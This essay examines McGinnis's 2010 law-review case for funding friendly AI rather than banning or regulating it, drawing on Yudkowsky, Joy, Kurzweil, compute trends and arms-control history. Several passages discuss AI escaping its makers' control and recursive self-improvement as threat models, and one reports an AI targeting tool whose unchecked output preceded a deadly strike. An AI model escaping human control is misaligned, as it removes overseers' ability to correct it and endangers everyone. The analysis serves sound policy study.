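# The 2010 law-review case for subsidizing friendly AI rather than regulating it

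## The debate over dangerous AI before 2010

John O. McGinnis, in *Accelerating AI* (2010), argued that the United States should fund research into artificial intelligence that does not endanger people, rather than prohibit AI or regulate it heavily. His main argument was that computing power had become so central to modern weapons that a country holding back its own researchers would strengthen the world's worst governments. Public funding, by contrast, might produce safe AI before dangerous AI. He also favored funding because he expected capable machines to help voters and officials judge the risks and benefits of other fast-moving technologies, such as nanotechnology and biotechnology. He thought the two common fears about AI, that machines would slip out of human control and that they would make war more destructive, were overblown.

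McGinnis was a law professor at Northwestern University and had been a senior lawyer at the US Department of Justice from 1987 to 1991. The Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page, *Professor John O. McGinnis*, lists constitutional law, antitrust and international trade among his fields. It also lists a course called Law in an Age of Accelerating Technology. In the essay, he credits conversations with Michael Abramowicz, with whom he taught a seminar on the same theme.

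McGinnis published the essay on April 19, 2010 in the Colloquy, which the Northwestern University Law Review had run since 2006 as an online companion for short, timely essays. (The review renamed it Northwestern University Law Review Online in 2014.) According to the review's *Frequently Asked Questions*, contributions typically run 3,000 to 6,000 words and can appear within a month or two, after the same source-checking as print articles. The essay also ran in print, in volume 104, issue 3, so citations give its pages as either 366–381 (Colloquy) or 1253–1270 (print).

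### The terms

McGinnis used "strong AI", now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), to mean machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving. He did not expect progress to stop at the human level, because the methods that produced such a machine could also improve it. He cited I. J. Good, who had made this argument in 1965.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "friendly AI," meant something different by it than the man who borrowed it. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design document of nearly book length, applied the term to AI systems whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, including systems that have improved themselves far past the human level. Including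 such systems rules out any safeguard that depends on the machine being unintelligent or misinformed, because the machine will outgrow it. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force, so its friendliness would have to lie in its own goals.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) summarized friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while it improves itself. They gave the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he does not want to kill people now. By the same logic, an AI with the right goals should decline to rewrite itself into one with the wrong goals.

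McGinnis adopted the term "friendly AI" without the engineering behind it. He defined friendly AI by its result, as human-like cognitive capacity "which will not autonomously decide to harm humans." Elsewhere he suggested a slightly different test, that AI should not harm humans or limit their freedom, whether through malevolence or stupidity. A machine that injures people by blundering fails the second test but not the first, because it has not decided to harm anyone. A machine that kills on a commander's order has arguably decided nothing autonomously either, which matters because the essay also defends robotic weapons.

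The remaining terms describe what a government might do. Relinquishment means giving up research that could lead to a dangerous technology. Regulation ranges from requiring tests before a system is released to banning it outright. Any such rule has to apply to everyone, especially people who think it foolish, so someone must find and punish violations. A subsidy affects only those who apply for the money. It requires no inspections of other laboratories, but it also places no new limits on careless ones. If a subsidy reduces danger at all, it does so indirectly, by changing what researchers choose to work on or by helping a careful project succeed before a careless one.

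McGinnis is not quite clear about how much restriction he opposes. In some passages he rejects "prohibiting or heavily regulating" AI, which would still allow light rules, but elsewhere he wants government to support AI rather than regulate it, which leaves very little room for rules of any kind.

### Joy, Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute

"Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", by Sun Microsystems co-founder and chief scientist Bill Joy, appeared in Wired in April 2000. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He cited the experience of the physicists who built the atomic bomb as evidence that a technical project can gain momentum before anyone has thought it through. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous.

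McGinnis, who was concerned with only one of the three technologies, took Joy's proposal to mean abandoning anything that could lead to strong AI. By his account, Joy wanted to achieve this mainly through a kind of Hippocratic oath, in which scientists and engineers would swear not to do AI research that could displace the human race. McGinnis thought the oath unworkable but took Joy seriously, because Joy acknowledged how large the benefits of AI might be and still judged the risk of losing control to be larger.

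The idea that responsibility lies with the people who build the machines has persisted. Sharma (2025) attributes the problem mainly to AI engineers who do not know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. This is a criticism of bad workmanship, whereas Joy worried that the work might succeed.

Joy did not dispute the optimists' facts. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) had become the standard statement of the optimistic view. Kurzweil, an inventor, held that computing power had grown exponentially for more than a century and would continue to do so until machine intelligence passed human intelligence within a few decades. He called the result the Singularity and described it, in a passage quoted in Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream*, as "a rupture in the fabric of human history." He expected biological and nonbiological intelligence to merge and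 people to live on as software. McGinnis summarized the outlook as a technological utopia of very high incomes and very long lives. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* called the movement a cult and used the nickname "rapture of the geeks."

The leading pessimist and the leading optimist disagreed about whether anyone could control strong AI, but both thought it was possible and fairly near. That agreement let McGinnis set aside most of Kurzweil's utopian predictions, keep his claim that technology was accelerating, and ask what a government should do about it.

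The Singularity Institute had been raising the question of AI policy since 2001. In the closing chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, on policy, Yudkowsky weighed three options, marking regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus sign.

He made two points against relinquishment. First, when Joy wrote that "we" must give up a technology, he assumed a unity that humanity does not have. If humanity had that unity, it could end world hunger more easily. Even if the United States and most other countries adopted a ban, computing power would keep growing until a country outside the ban could build AI, then a faction, then a lone hacker in a basement. Second, attempting a ban would do damage even if it failed. It would drive projects out of public view, cripple the spread of safety ideas through academia, and give the lead to people less likely to care about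 safety. McGinnis makes recognizably the same argument when he warns about the worst nations on earth, but he puts geopolitics first.

Yudkowsky objected to regulation for different reasons, mostly to do with knowledge. He expected legislators to favor rules that sound strict, such as unbreakable commands modeled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which he thought rested on a false picture of AI as a captive trying to break free. He thought even a correct theory would be hard to turn into law, and compared the attempt to a statute requiring programmers to write modular code. Programmers who understood the idea would follow it anyway, and the others would produce code that merely looked modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a friendly result and also let a court check compliance. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge how well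 a project was doing.

The remaining option was selective support, which meant choosing a desirable technology and helping it advance. This appealed to Yudkowsky because even a little support does some good at once, whereas a ban does nothing until its backers have won political power.

The strategy works only if a careful project can keep up with a careless one. He estimated that making an AI friendly should take at least ten times fewer programmer-hours than building the rest of it, so the burden would be slight compared with ordinary differences in talent and funding. But if computing power is so abundant that people can evolve an AI by brute-force search instead of designing it, friendliness becomes harder to secure and may take most of the effort, and a project that cheated would win. Humanity might survive that situation with ten leading competitors, he wrote, but not with a hundred.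 Developers today train their systems with enormous amounts of computation and do not design the goals by hand, so their situation is closer to his unfavorable case than to the one behind his estimate.

McGinnis cited this document repeatedly. In a footnote he said that his recommendations "differ somewhat" from the Institute's. He wrote that both considered relinquishment infeasible, but that the Institute seemed to want government not to intervene, whereas he wanted it to help. The footnote cites sections 4.2.1 and 4.2.2 of the web edition, which evidently match the sections on regulation and relinquishment numbered 6.2.1 and 6.2.2 in the archived PDF. It does not mention the section on selective support, which comes directly after them.

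McGinnis's reading of Yudkowsky as "hands-off" is therefore partly fair. Yudkowsky wanted no legislation, and he recommended support for independent efforts and the Institute itself without mentioning public grants. But "hands-off" covers both declining to regulate and declining to fund, and Yudkowsky had argued only for the first. The 2010 essay's central argument, that safe AI should be sped up because nobody can stop dangerous AI, was already nine years old. McGinnis added the proposal that government fund the work through grants, awarded on the advice of expert panels.

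Yudkowsky might not have welcomed the addition. He distrusted committees of distinguished scientists on this subject, and asked why convening one would solve the problem of friendliness if it would not solve the problem of AI. He also thought that official favor for any one theory would damage progress on the others. He was writing about boards with the power to compel. A grant panel cannot halt a project it declines to fund, but it can still favor the wrong theory.

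### Why the essay appeared when it did

The immediate prompt was two newspaper articles. John Markoff's *The Coming Superbrain*, published in the New York Times on May 23, 2009, began with the latest Terminator film and its murderous military computer, then turned to people who took the prospect of superhuman machines seriously. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected the question of whether to build such machines to dominate the century's politics and perhaps end in global war. The article also discussed Yudkowsky, bringing his idea of friendly AI to a general readership eleven months before McGinnis took up the term.

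The second article, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man," ran in July. McGinnis cited it for the fear of computer-driven warfare, but the headline and a long extract in Commonweal suggest a wider subject. The extract presents Joy as the alarmed technologist and Kurzweil as the enthusiast, the same pairing McGinnis would use. The article reported on a meeting that February at Asilomar in California, where the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had convened a panel of researchers to consider where their work might lead. Eric Horvitz, the association's president, was wary of the more excited talk. "Technologists are replacing religion," he told the Times, and he likened their ideas to the Rapture. The panel as a whole doubted that an intelligence explosion was coming, but its members wanted more research into predicting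 and checking the behavior of complex systems.

Drones were a concrete example of the military side of the worry. McGinnis cited figures from P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* showing that the United States had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007. Less than four weeks before his essay appeared, a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rise of the Drones."

Lawyers had contributed little to the debate by 2010. McGinnis felt he had to explain why the topic belonged in a law review, and he pointed out that travel to the moon had once been science fiction too. The only earlier legal work on AI he cited was a 1992 article by Lawrence Solum on whether an artificial intelligence could serve as a trustee. That has since changed. Members of the 118th Congress (2023–2025) proposed more than 150 bills concerning AI, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the scholarship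 on adapting regulation to the digital age as massive.

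## The 2010 forecast of human-level AI and how it turned out

Lawyers in 2010 had no particular reason to take Joy and Kurzweil's word that strong AI was possible and fairly near, so McGinnis set out three premises on which it depends. The first, functionalism, is the view that thinking depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, so a computer could in principle think as well as a brain. The second is that hardware will become powerful enough to match human thought, and the third is that programmers will find the software to make use of it. McGinnis aimed to show that strong AI was "quite plausible" and did not claim to have proved any of the premises.

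### Functionalism and the Chinese room

McGinnis took part of his statement of functionalism from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. They held in 1976 that a physical system that manipulates symbols in the right way can act intelligently. The philosopher John Searle was the best-known opponent of this idea. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a closed room with a rulebook in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and sends back the shapes it prescribes, and the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

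McGinnis gave the usual reply, which he credited to Daniel Dennett, that the man is only one part of the system and the whole system, including the rulebook, does understand Chinese. Searle had already answered in 1980 that if the man memorized the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply then say that the memorized program amounts to a second mind running inside the first, and that the man has no more access to its thoughts than a single neuron has to his. The dispute has changed little since, because each side starts from a different idea of what understanding is.

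McGinnis's policy case does not depend on refuting Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle grants that the room's answers are perfect and denies only that the program has a mind. He used "strong AI" for the claim that it does, while McGinnis used the term for machines that can perform at a human level. A machine that can design a pathogen is equally dangerous whether or not it understands biology, so every policy question in the essay would remain even if Searle were entirely right.

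On performance, the evidence since 2010 favors McGinnis. Language models now converse fluently in Chinese and many other languages. They learn to do this from examples, whereas Newell and Simon expected machines to follow rules for manipulating symbols. The models' success supports the claim that intelligent behavior does not require a brain, but counts against the narrower claim that it must consist of manipulating explicit symbols by rule.

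### Hardware and the million-fold figure

McGinnis based his hardware forecast on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. Citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, he projected that computers thirty years later would probably be a million times more powerful than those of 2010.

McGinnis's figure of a millionfold gain over thirty years requires a doubling every eighteen months, or twenty doublings in all (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). But he gives a range of eighteen months to two years per doubling. At two years, there would be only fifteen doublings, for a gain of about 33,000 (2¹⁵). He doesn't mention that the slower pace would make the gain 32 times smaller.

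He had some historical support for the faster pace. He repeated Kurzweil's claim that a cell phone was a thousand times more powerful and a million times cheaper than all the computers at MIT in 1965. That is a billion-fold gain in computing per dollar, or about thirty doublings in 43 years, one every seventeen months. But Moore's law counts transistors, not computing per dollar. The two moved together for decades because smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. That link weakened around 2005, when shrinking a transistor stopped cutting its power use in proportion. Computations per unit of energy had doubled about every year and a half from the 1950s to 2000, but doubled only about every 2.6 years after that.

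Chip makers turned to putting more processors side by side instead of making each one faster. This helps only with work that can be split into many small calculations done at the same time, and the work of neural networks turned out to be of this kind.

### Chess, driving and the software premise

McGinnis thought it far too harsh to say, as critics in 2010 could, that AI had little to show for fifty years of work, and he gave two examples of progress. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2007 a robot car from Carnegie Mellon University won a race through city streets organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He admitted that chess is a completely formal system and that driving poses a limited set of problems, but he expected AI to progress from formal, predictable settings to informal ones.

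The examples are weaker than he suggested. Deep Blue searched some 200 million positions a second and judged them by criteria that its programmers had largely tuned by hand, a method that did not show how to build a machine that could do anything else. The driverless-car race took place on a closed air base with traffic that the organizers supplied, so it did not quite show that cars could "autonomously navigate city traffic," as he wrote. Waymo did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

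His third piece of evidence was better. He cited a remark in The Economist that improvements in algorithms had for decades mattered as much as Moore's law. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured how fast the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen about thirteenfold a year, faster than the price of computing ever fell. Cheaper chips can explain only about a 1.5-fold fall a year. Most of the rest must come from better training methods and models that do the same work with less computation.

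### The dated forecasts

McGinnis never gave a year for strong AI. He did attach dates to several other predictions, nearly all of them borrowed.

| Forecast in the 2010 essay | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers generate testable hypotheses | 2020 | Met, in a narrow sense before he wrote |
| Most US military aircraft may be unmanned | 2020 | Missed, unless small hand-launched drones count |
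| Hardware matches a human brain | 2025–2030 | Depends on which estimate of the brain one accepts |
| Moore's law continues | At least 2029 | Already missed at the pace he defined |
| Robots may do most of the fighting in wars | 2030–2035 | Not yet due |
| Computers are a million times more powerful | 2040 | Not yet due; chips are behind the required pace |

McGinnis cited a 2006 Nature article by the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton when discussing computer-generated hypotheses. Muggleton had already worked on a "robot scientist" that formed hypotheses in the laboratory. In 2009, Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University reported that the robot's successor, Adam, had proposed which yeast genes produce certain enzymes, run the experiments and interpreted the results. McGinnis hoped for a broader use, in which computers would draw rival explanations of social trends from the data and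 pick the best supported. Social scientists did not work that way in 2020. Language models now generate hypotheses on any subject on request, but someone still has to test them.

The forecast about aircraft came from a 2005 article in the Washington Times. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) recount in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that Congress had told the armed forces in 2000 to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. The deep-strike fleet still had crews in 2010. The Congressional Research Service counted almost a third of all US military aircraft as unmanned by early 2012, but most of these were Ravens, small planes launched by hand. In 2020 nearly all American fighters, bombers, tankers and transports still carried pilots. McGinnis was right about the direction and had hedged the claim with "may", but the crewed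 fleet lasted longer than he expected.

The prediction about Moore's law is harder to judge, because people disagree about what would count as the law's end. McGinnis relied on Pat Gelsinger, then a senior Intel executive, for the claim that it would last until at least 2029. An interview with Gelsinger from SYS-CON Media (2008) suggests that the date was uncertain. Gelsinger compared the law to driving on a foggy night and said that Intel had always been able to see about ten years ahead, which at the time meant to about 2018.

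Later, as Intel's chief executive, Gelsinger put the doubling time at "closer to every three years," according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*. He still expected a chip package with a trillion transistors by 2030, ten times the largest then available. If the three-year pace had held since 2010 and continued to 2040, there would be ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold instead of a millionfold.

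Measurements of chips also show a slowdown. *The pace of progress 4 years later* found that the densest chips on sale had only about 35 percent more transistors per unit area than Apple's M1, released in 2020. Doubling every two years would have quadrupled the density in four years. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the slowdown, since the M1 was ahead of the trend and a new generation of chips was about to appear.

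In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025), a chip analyst who had defended the law for forty years, thought the economics mattered more. Hutcheson declared the law dead because the cost of a given area of silicon was rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. Fitting more transistors on a chip therefore no longer makes them cheaper, and the law was important because prices fell. The industry is still shrinking its circuits. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reported that the Belgian research institute imec has a plan for smaller ones that runs to 2038, but the same plan redefines Moore's law. By McGinnis's definition, a doubling every eighteen months to two years, the law has already failed.

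### Why nobody can say when a computer matches a brain

Any estimate of the brain's operations per second depends on what counts as an operation. One method counts synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal one another. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ of them. If it has 10¹⁴, each handles one signal a second, and each signal is worth one computer operation, the brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second. If it has 10¹⁵, each handles ten signals a second, and reproducing what each signal does takes a hundred operations, the estimate is 10¹⁸. All of these assumptions are defensible, but the two estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand.

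Moravec worked from the brain's functions instead of its neurons. He estimated the computing needed to do what the retina does, such as detecting edges and motion, and scaled it up to the size of the whole brain, which gave about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Kurzweil, in the book McGinnis cited, estimated 10¹⁶ for reproducing what the brain does. Copying an individual brain, rather than matching its abilities, would take far more. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the electrical behavior of neurons in detail would take about 10²² operations a second.

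An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for AI training. One H100 exceeds Moravec's estimate for the brain, and about ten match Kurzweil's. The largest known AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Its 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second are about a seventh of what the detailed simulation would need. McGinnis's essay does not specify whether "a computer" means a single chip or a whole data center. Depending on that and on which estimate is used, the milestone he expected between 2025 and 2030 was either passed long ago or is still some way off.

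The comparison between computers and the brain also mattered less than he thought, because nobody built a capable AI by waiting for a machine as powerful as a brain and then programming a mind to run on it.

### What drove progress

McGinnis asked whether programmers would be able to provide the software. They eventually provided software that learns. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. In training, a program compares the output with the right answer, changes each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. For a language model, the right answer is at first the next word or fragment of a text, so almost anything people have written can serve as training material. Researchers had known the basic method for decades. In 2012, a group at the University of Toronto used two graphics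 cards made for video games to train a network on over a million labeled photographs, and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. McGinnis's essay, published two years earlier, does not discuss neural networks.

Networks of this kind improve fairly reliably with more data and computation. The research group Epoch AI found that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a million-fold increase would take less than nine years.

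Better chips account for a small part of this growth. The performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, while the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 1.49 by 3.5 gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth, which suggests that higher spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The split is approximate because the figures cover different periods.

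The 49 percent figure fits McGinnis's forecast better than the transistor counts do. It means a doubling every 1.7 years, well within the range he gave for Moore's law, and would produce a roughly 150,000-fold gain over thirty years. But the figure covers only three years, and the improvement was uneven. Prices hardly moved until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

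He had expected computing to become abundant by getting cheaper, but it became abundant mainly because companies bought so much more of it. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Growth in spending runs into limits sooner than miniaturization does. Another three years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's bill to about $2.5 trillion a year. Chip supply is also a limit, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the computation used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the main trends to continue through 2030.

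### How much AI can now do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about 50 minutes for the best models, and it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024 on. A later summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), gives the doubling time as four months. By November 2026 METR had added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the models' abilities were also getting harder to measure.

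The speed of the trend is better established than the task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including for tasks that some or all of the human testers failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

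A larger doubt is that the gains are clearest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which developers can train models to do by rewarding correct answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR also found weaknesses when it tested models' judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the results useful, though the best recent models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

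This is close to the order McGinnis predicted, with formal problems first and informal ones later. It also makes his definition of strong AI awkward to apply, because current models have a great deal of the "general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving" when answers can be checked but are weaker, though improving, at choosing which problems are worth solving.

### Machines that improve machines

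McGinnis borrowed I. J. Good's argument that progress would not stop at the human level. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work would also design better machines, which would design better ones still. McGinnis added that machines could share what they learned more readily than people can. He called Good's conclusion "generally conceded," which was too strong, since the AAAI panel at Asilomar had doubted it the year before.

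Sotala and Yampolskiy later distinguished several ways AI might improve rapidly. A new idea might let AI run on far less hardware, AI might design faster chips, or it might become clever enough to improve its own software quickly. Software improvements, unlike new chips, would not have to wait for manufacturing. Researchers can now begin to measure how much AI contributes to these software improvements.

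METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside one leading company. Readers took from it an estimate of about a factor of two. Outsiders cannot properly check that estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

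Even a reliable factor of two would not settle whether Good was right, because progress can speed up without continuing to accelerate. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in AI leads, through better research, to a further 8 percent, then 6.4 percent, and so on. The total improvement levels off at about 50 percent. If the 10 percent leads to 12 percent instead, and each round keeps growing in this way, Good's explosion follows. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thought the link from better AI to more research labor was much stronger than he had believed. He was less sure that more labor would keep producing more progress, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and some new methods may only show up in larger models. He argued that the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would block any large speed-up, but that a shortage could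 still limit progress later. He became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

### What follows for the policy

The missed dates do little to weaken McGinnis's argument, which needed strong AI only to be plausible, and it is far more plausible now than when he wrote. The forecast gives a government a reason to have some policy on AI, but the case for choosing subsidy over the alternatives has to rest on other arguments. Joy, for example, accepted much the same forecast and wanted to stop development.

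McGinnis also argued that support would be worthwhile even if AI never equaled human intelligence, because it could still offer useful insights on unsolved problems and help society make decisions. This is a reasonable argument for funding AI in general. But a government that expects only better tools for analyzing data has no special reason to insist on friendly AI, because such tools will not decide on their own to harm anyone. The friendliness requirement is justified only if strong AI is a serious possibility.

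The pace of progress matters more to the proposal than any of the dates. McGinnis wanted to start with a modest program and expand it once it had shown results, which is sensible if the technology takes decades. But if the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double twelve times during a single four-year grant.

Most of the progress came from spending rather than Moore's law, so the leading systems belong to the few companies that can afford them. If Moore's law had been the main cause, powerful computing would have become cheap for everyone at about the same time, including rogue governments and hobbyists. The difference matters for McGinnis's case against bans, which assumed that people could do AI research in a garage.

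## Why the article said bans and strict rules would fail

In Part III of the essay, which runs two pages, McGinnis argued that no government could stop dangerous AI by forbidding it. He was responding both to people who, like Joy, wanted to give up every technology that might lead to strong AI, and to people who only wanted to keep AI out of weapons. Both groups, he wrote, would have to turn their aims into specific legal prohibitions, which would certainly fail.

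1. Nations are unlikely to give up advances in computing on their own, because military strength depends on them.
2. If the United States did so anyway, the world would lose the protection of its leading power, and rogue states would have more reason to develop AI.
3. That leaves a global treaty. But rogue states do not give up nuclear weapons, which bring them power and prestige, and nobody can check that they have stopped making them.
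4. Checking would be far harder for AI, because AI research is cheap, needs little equipment and can succeed in many different ways.
5. Joy's own idea, an oath for scientists, would not hold them back.
6. Even a country that wanted to ban AI research only within its borders would struggle to enforce the ban, because the work is easy to do and pays well.
7. A treaty is therefore a "nonstarter," and governments should neither relinquish AI nor regulate it heavily.

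Others besides Yudkowsky had already made this argument. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, described believers in the Singularity who expected competition between jurisdictions to defeat any regulation, and who sometimes compared this to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. McGinnis limited his version to "current technology and current geopolitics," both of which have changed since.

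### Giving up AI alone

McGinnis called the United States a commercial republic and the world's hegemon. He argued that it gains more from peace than any other country, so it has a reason to pay for keeping the peace, and that it is strong enough to do so. He had made this argument about incentives in 2007 with the law professor Ilya Somin. It explains why a dominant trading power might police the world, but such a power could still do it badly or start wars of its own, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

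A more recent case involves AI directly. On February 28, 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) attributes the strike to Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, which had probably relied on old data that still marked the school as a military compound. Whether the war as a whole counts against McGinnis depends on one's view of the Iranian government, since he would presumably have wanted the leading power to restrain it. The school strike is stronger evidence against him, because he expected the United States to be more careful with such weapons than other countries, and its officers seem to have relied on Maven without checking its output.

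To argue against the United States giving up AI unilaterally, he needed only the weaker premise that the country that would take the lead is worse. Many people who would never call America the guardian of peace would accept that. The new leader would probably be China, rather than Iran or North Korea, the rogue states he named. According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, while Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by more than fourteen. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would probably take the lead within about a year, unless they depend heavily on copying American models. This is the strongest part of his argument, and the evidence for it is much better now than it was in 2010.

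McGinnis's claim about the incentives of rogue states is less secure. If the United States, the strongest competitor, gave up military AI, even a modest AI program might bring a military advantage, so a hostile government would have more to gain from one. But governments also arm out of fear, and McGinnis did not consider that a hostile government would have less to fear from a United States without military AI.

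These arguments don't address Joy's fear that nobody would be able to control the machines. If an AI escapes its makers' control, their nationality hardly matters. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) pointed out that such an accident would threaten everyone, while the benefits of building AI first would go mainly to the winner. Each competitor therefore has a reason to accept more risk than is good for the world, and the one least worried about the danger is the most likely to win. A government convinced that it would handle AI most safely will find it easy to justify hurrying. On this view, the competition that McGinnis gave as a reason against restraint is a large part of the danger and a reason to seek a treaty.

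### What inspectors could do about nuclear weapons

McGinnis thought a treaty would fail because checking a ban on nuclear weapons was already "a task beyond the capability of international institutions." This claim was too strong even in 2010. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) covers sixteen treaties: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, six agreements limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and four test bans. In the early 1990s, international inspectors confirmed that South Africa had dismantled its small arsenal. Eleven days before the essay appeared, the United States and Russia signed New START, which allowed each side up to eighteen inspections a year on the other's territory.

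North Korea is a poor example of the verification problem he had in mind, because verification worked there. In 1992, inspectors discovered that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. Other governments then failed to make North Korea comply, which is a serious but separate problem for any treaty.

He was closer to the truth about politics. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded seventeen agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification is possible, but that adversaries accept it only when each feels vulnerable and they have some trust in each other.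 An opponent of treaties could accept these findings and still argue that the time for such agreements has passed.

McGinnis dismissed a treaty limited to AI weapons just as firmly. His comparison with disarmament fits such a treaty less well, because a treaty can restrict how armies use a weapon and leave research alone. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines arms control to include limits on use as well as on research and production, and concludes that agreements on AI would be difficult but might be feasible in some cases. One precedent is the ban on cluster munitions, which a group of states negotiated outside the United Nations forum where any member could block a decision. It was signed by 111 states, but not by the United States, Russia or China, and both Russia and Ukraine have since used the weapons. Wan and colleagues still think the ban is worthwhile because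 it has damaged the reputation of those who ignore it, but the governments that stayed out are the ones McGinnis was worried about.

### Nuclear weapons and AI compared

He gave several reasons why AI would be harder to control than the bomb, and the facts behind most of them have changed.

| | Nuclear weapons in the essay | AI in the essay | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | Relatively few technologies | Many, with more to come | Leading developers all train large neural networks |
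| Infrastructure | Substantial | A garage | Data centers with many thousands of specialized chips |
| Cost | Beyond most groups except states | Within the means of a college | Hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest training runs |
| Commercial value | Narrower | Lucrative in many fields | Larger than he suggested |
| Verification | Beyond international institutions | Far harder still | Large training runs are visible; copies of a finished model are not |

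As McGinnis said, there may be many ways to build strong AI, but the leading developers have all settled on one. An agreement limited to very large training runs would cover all of them today, but it would stop working if someone found a method that needed far less computing, and nobody can rule that out.

He expected profits to make a ban hard to enforce, because people would go on doing the research for the money. They have, but he did not foresee that the money would also pay for data centers visible from space, which could make a ban easier to enforce.

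### Whether the research fits in a garage

McGinnis wrote that "artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage" and that institutions "no richer than colleges" were doing it. He was right at the time. Alex Krizhevsky, a Toronto student, trained the prize-winning image network of 2012 on two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house.

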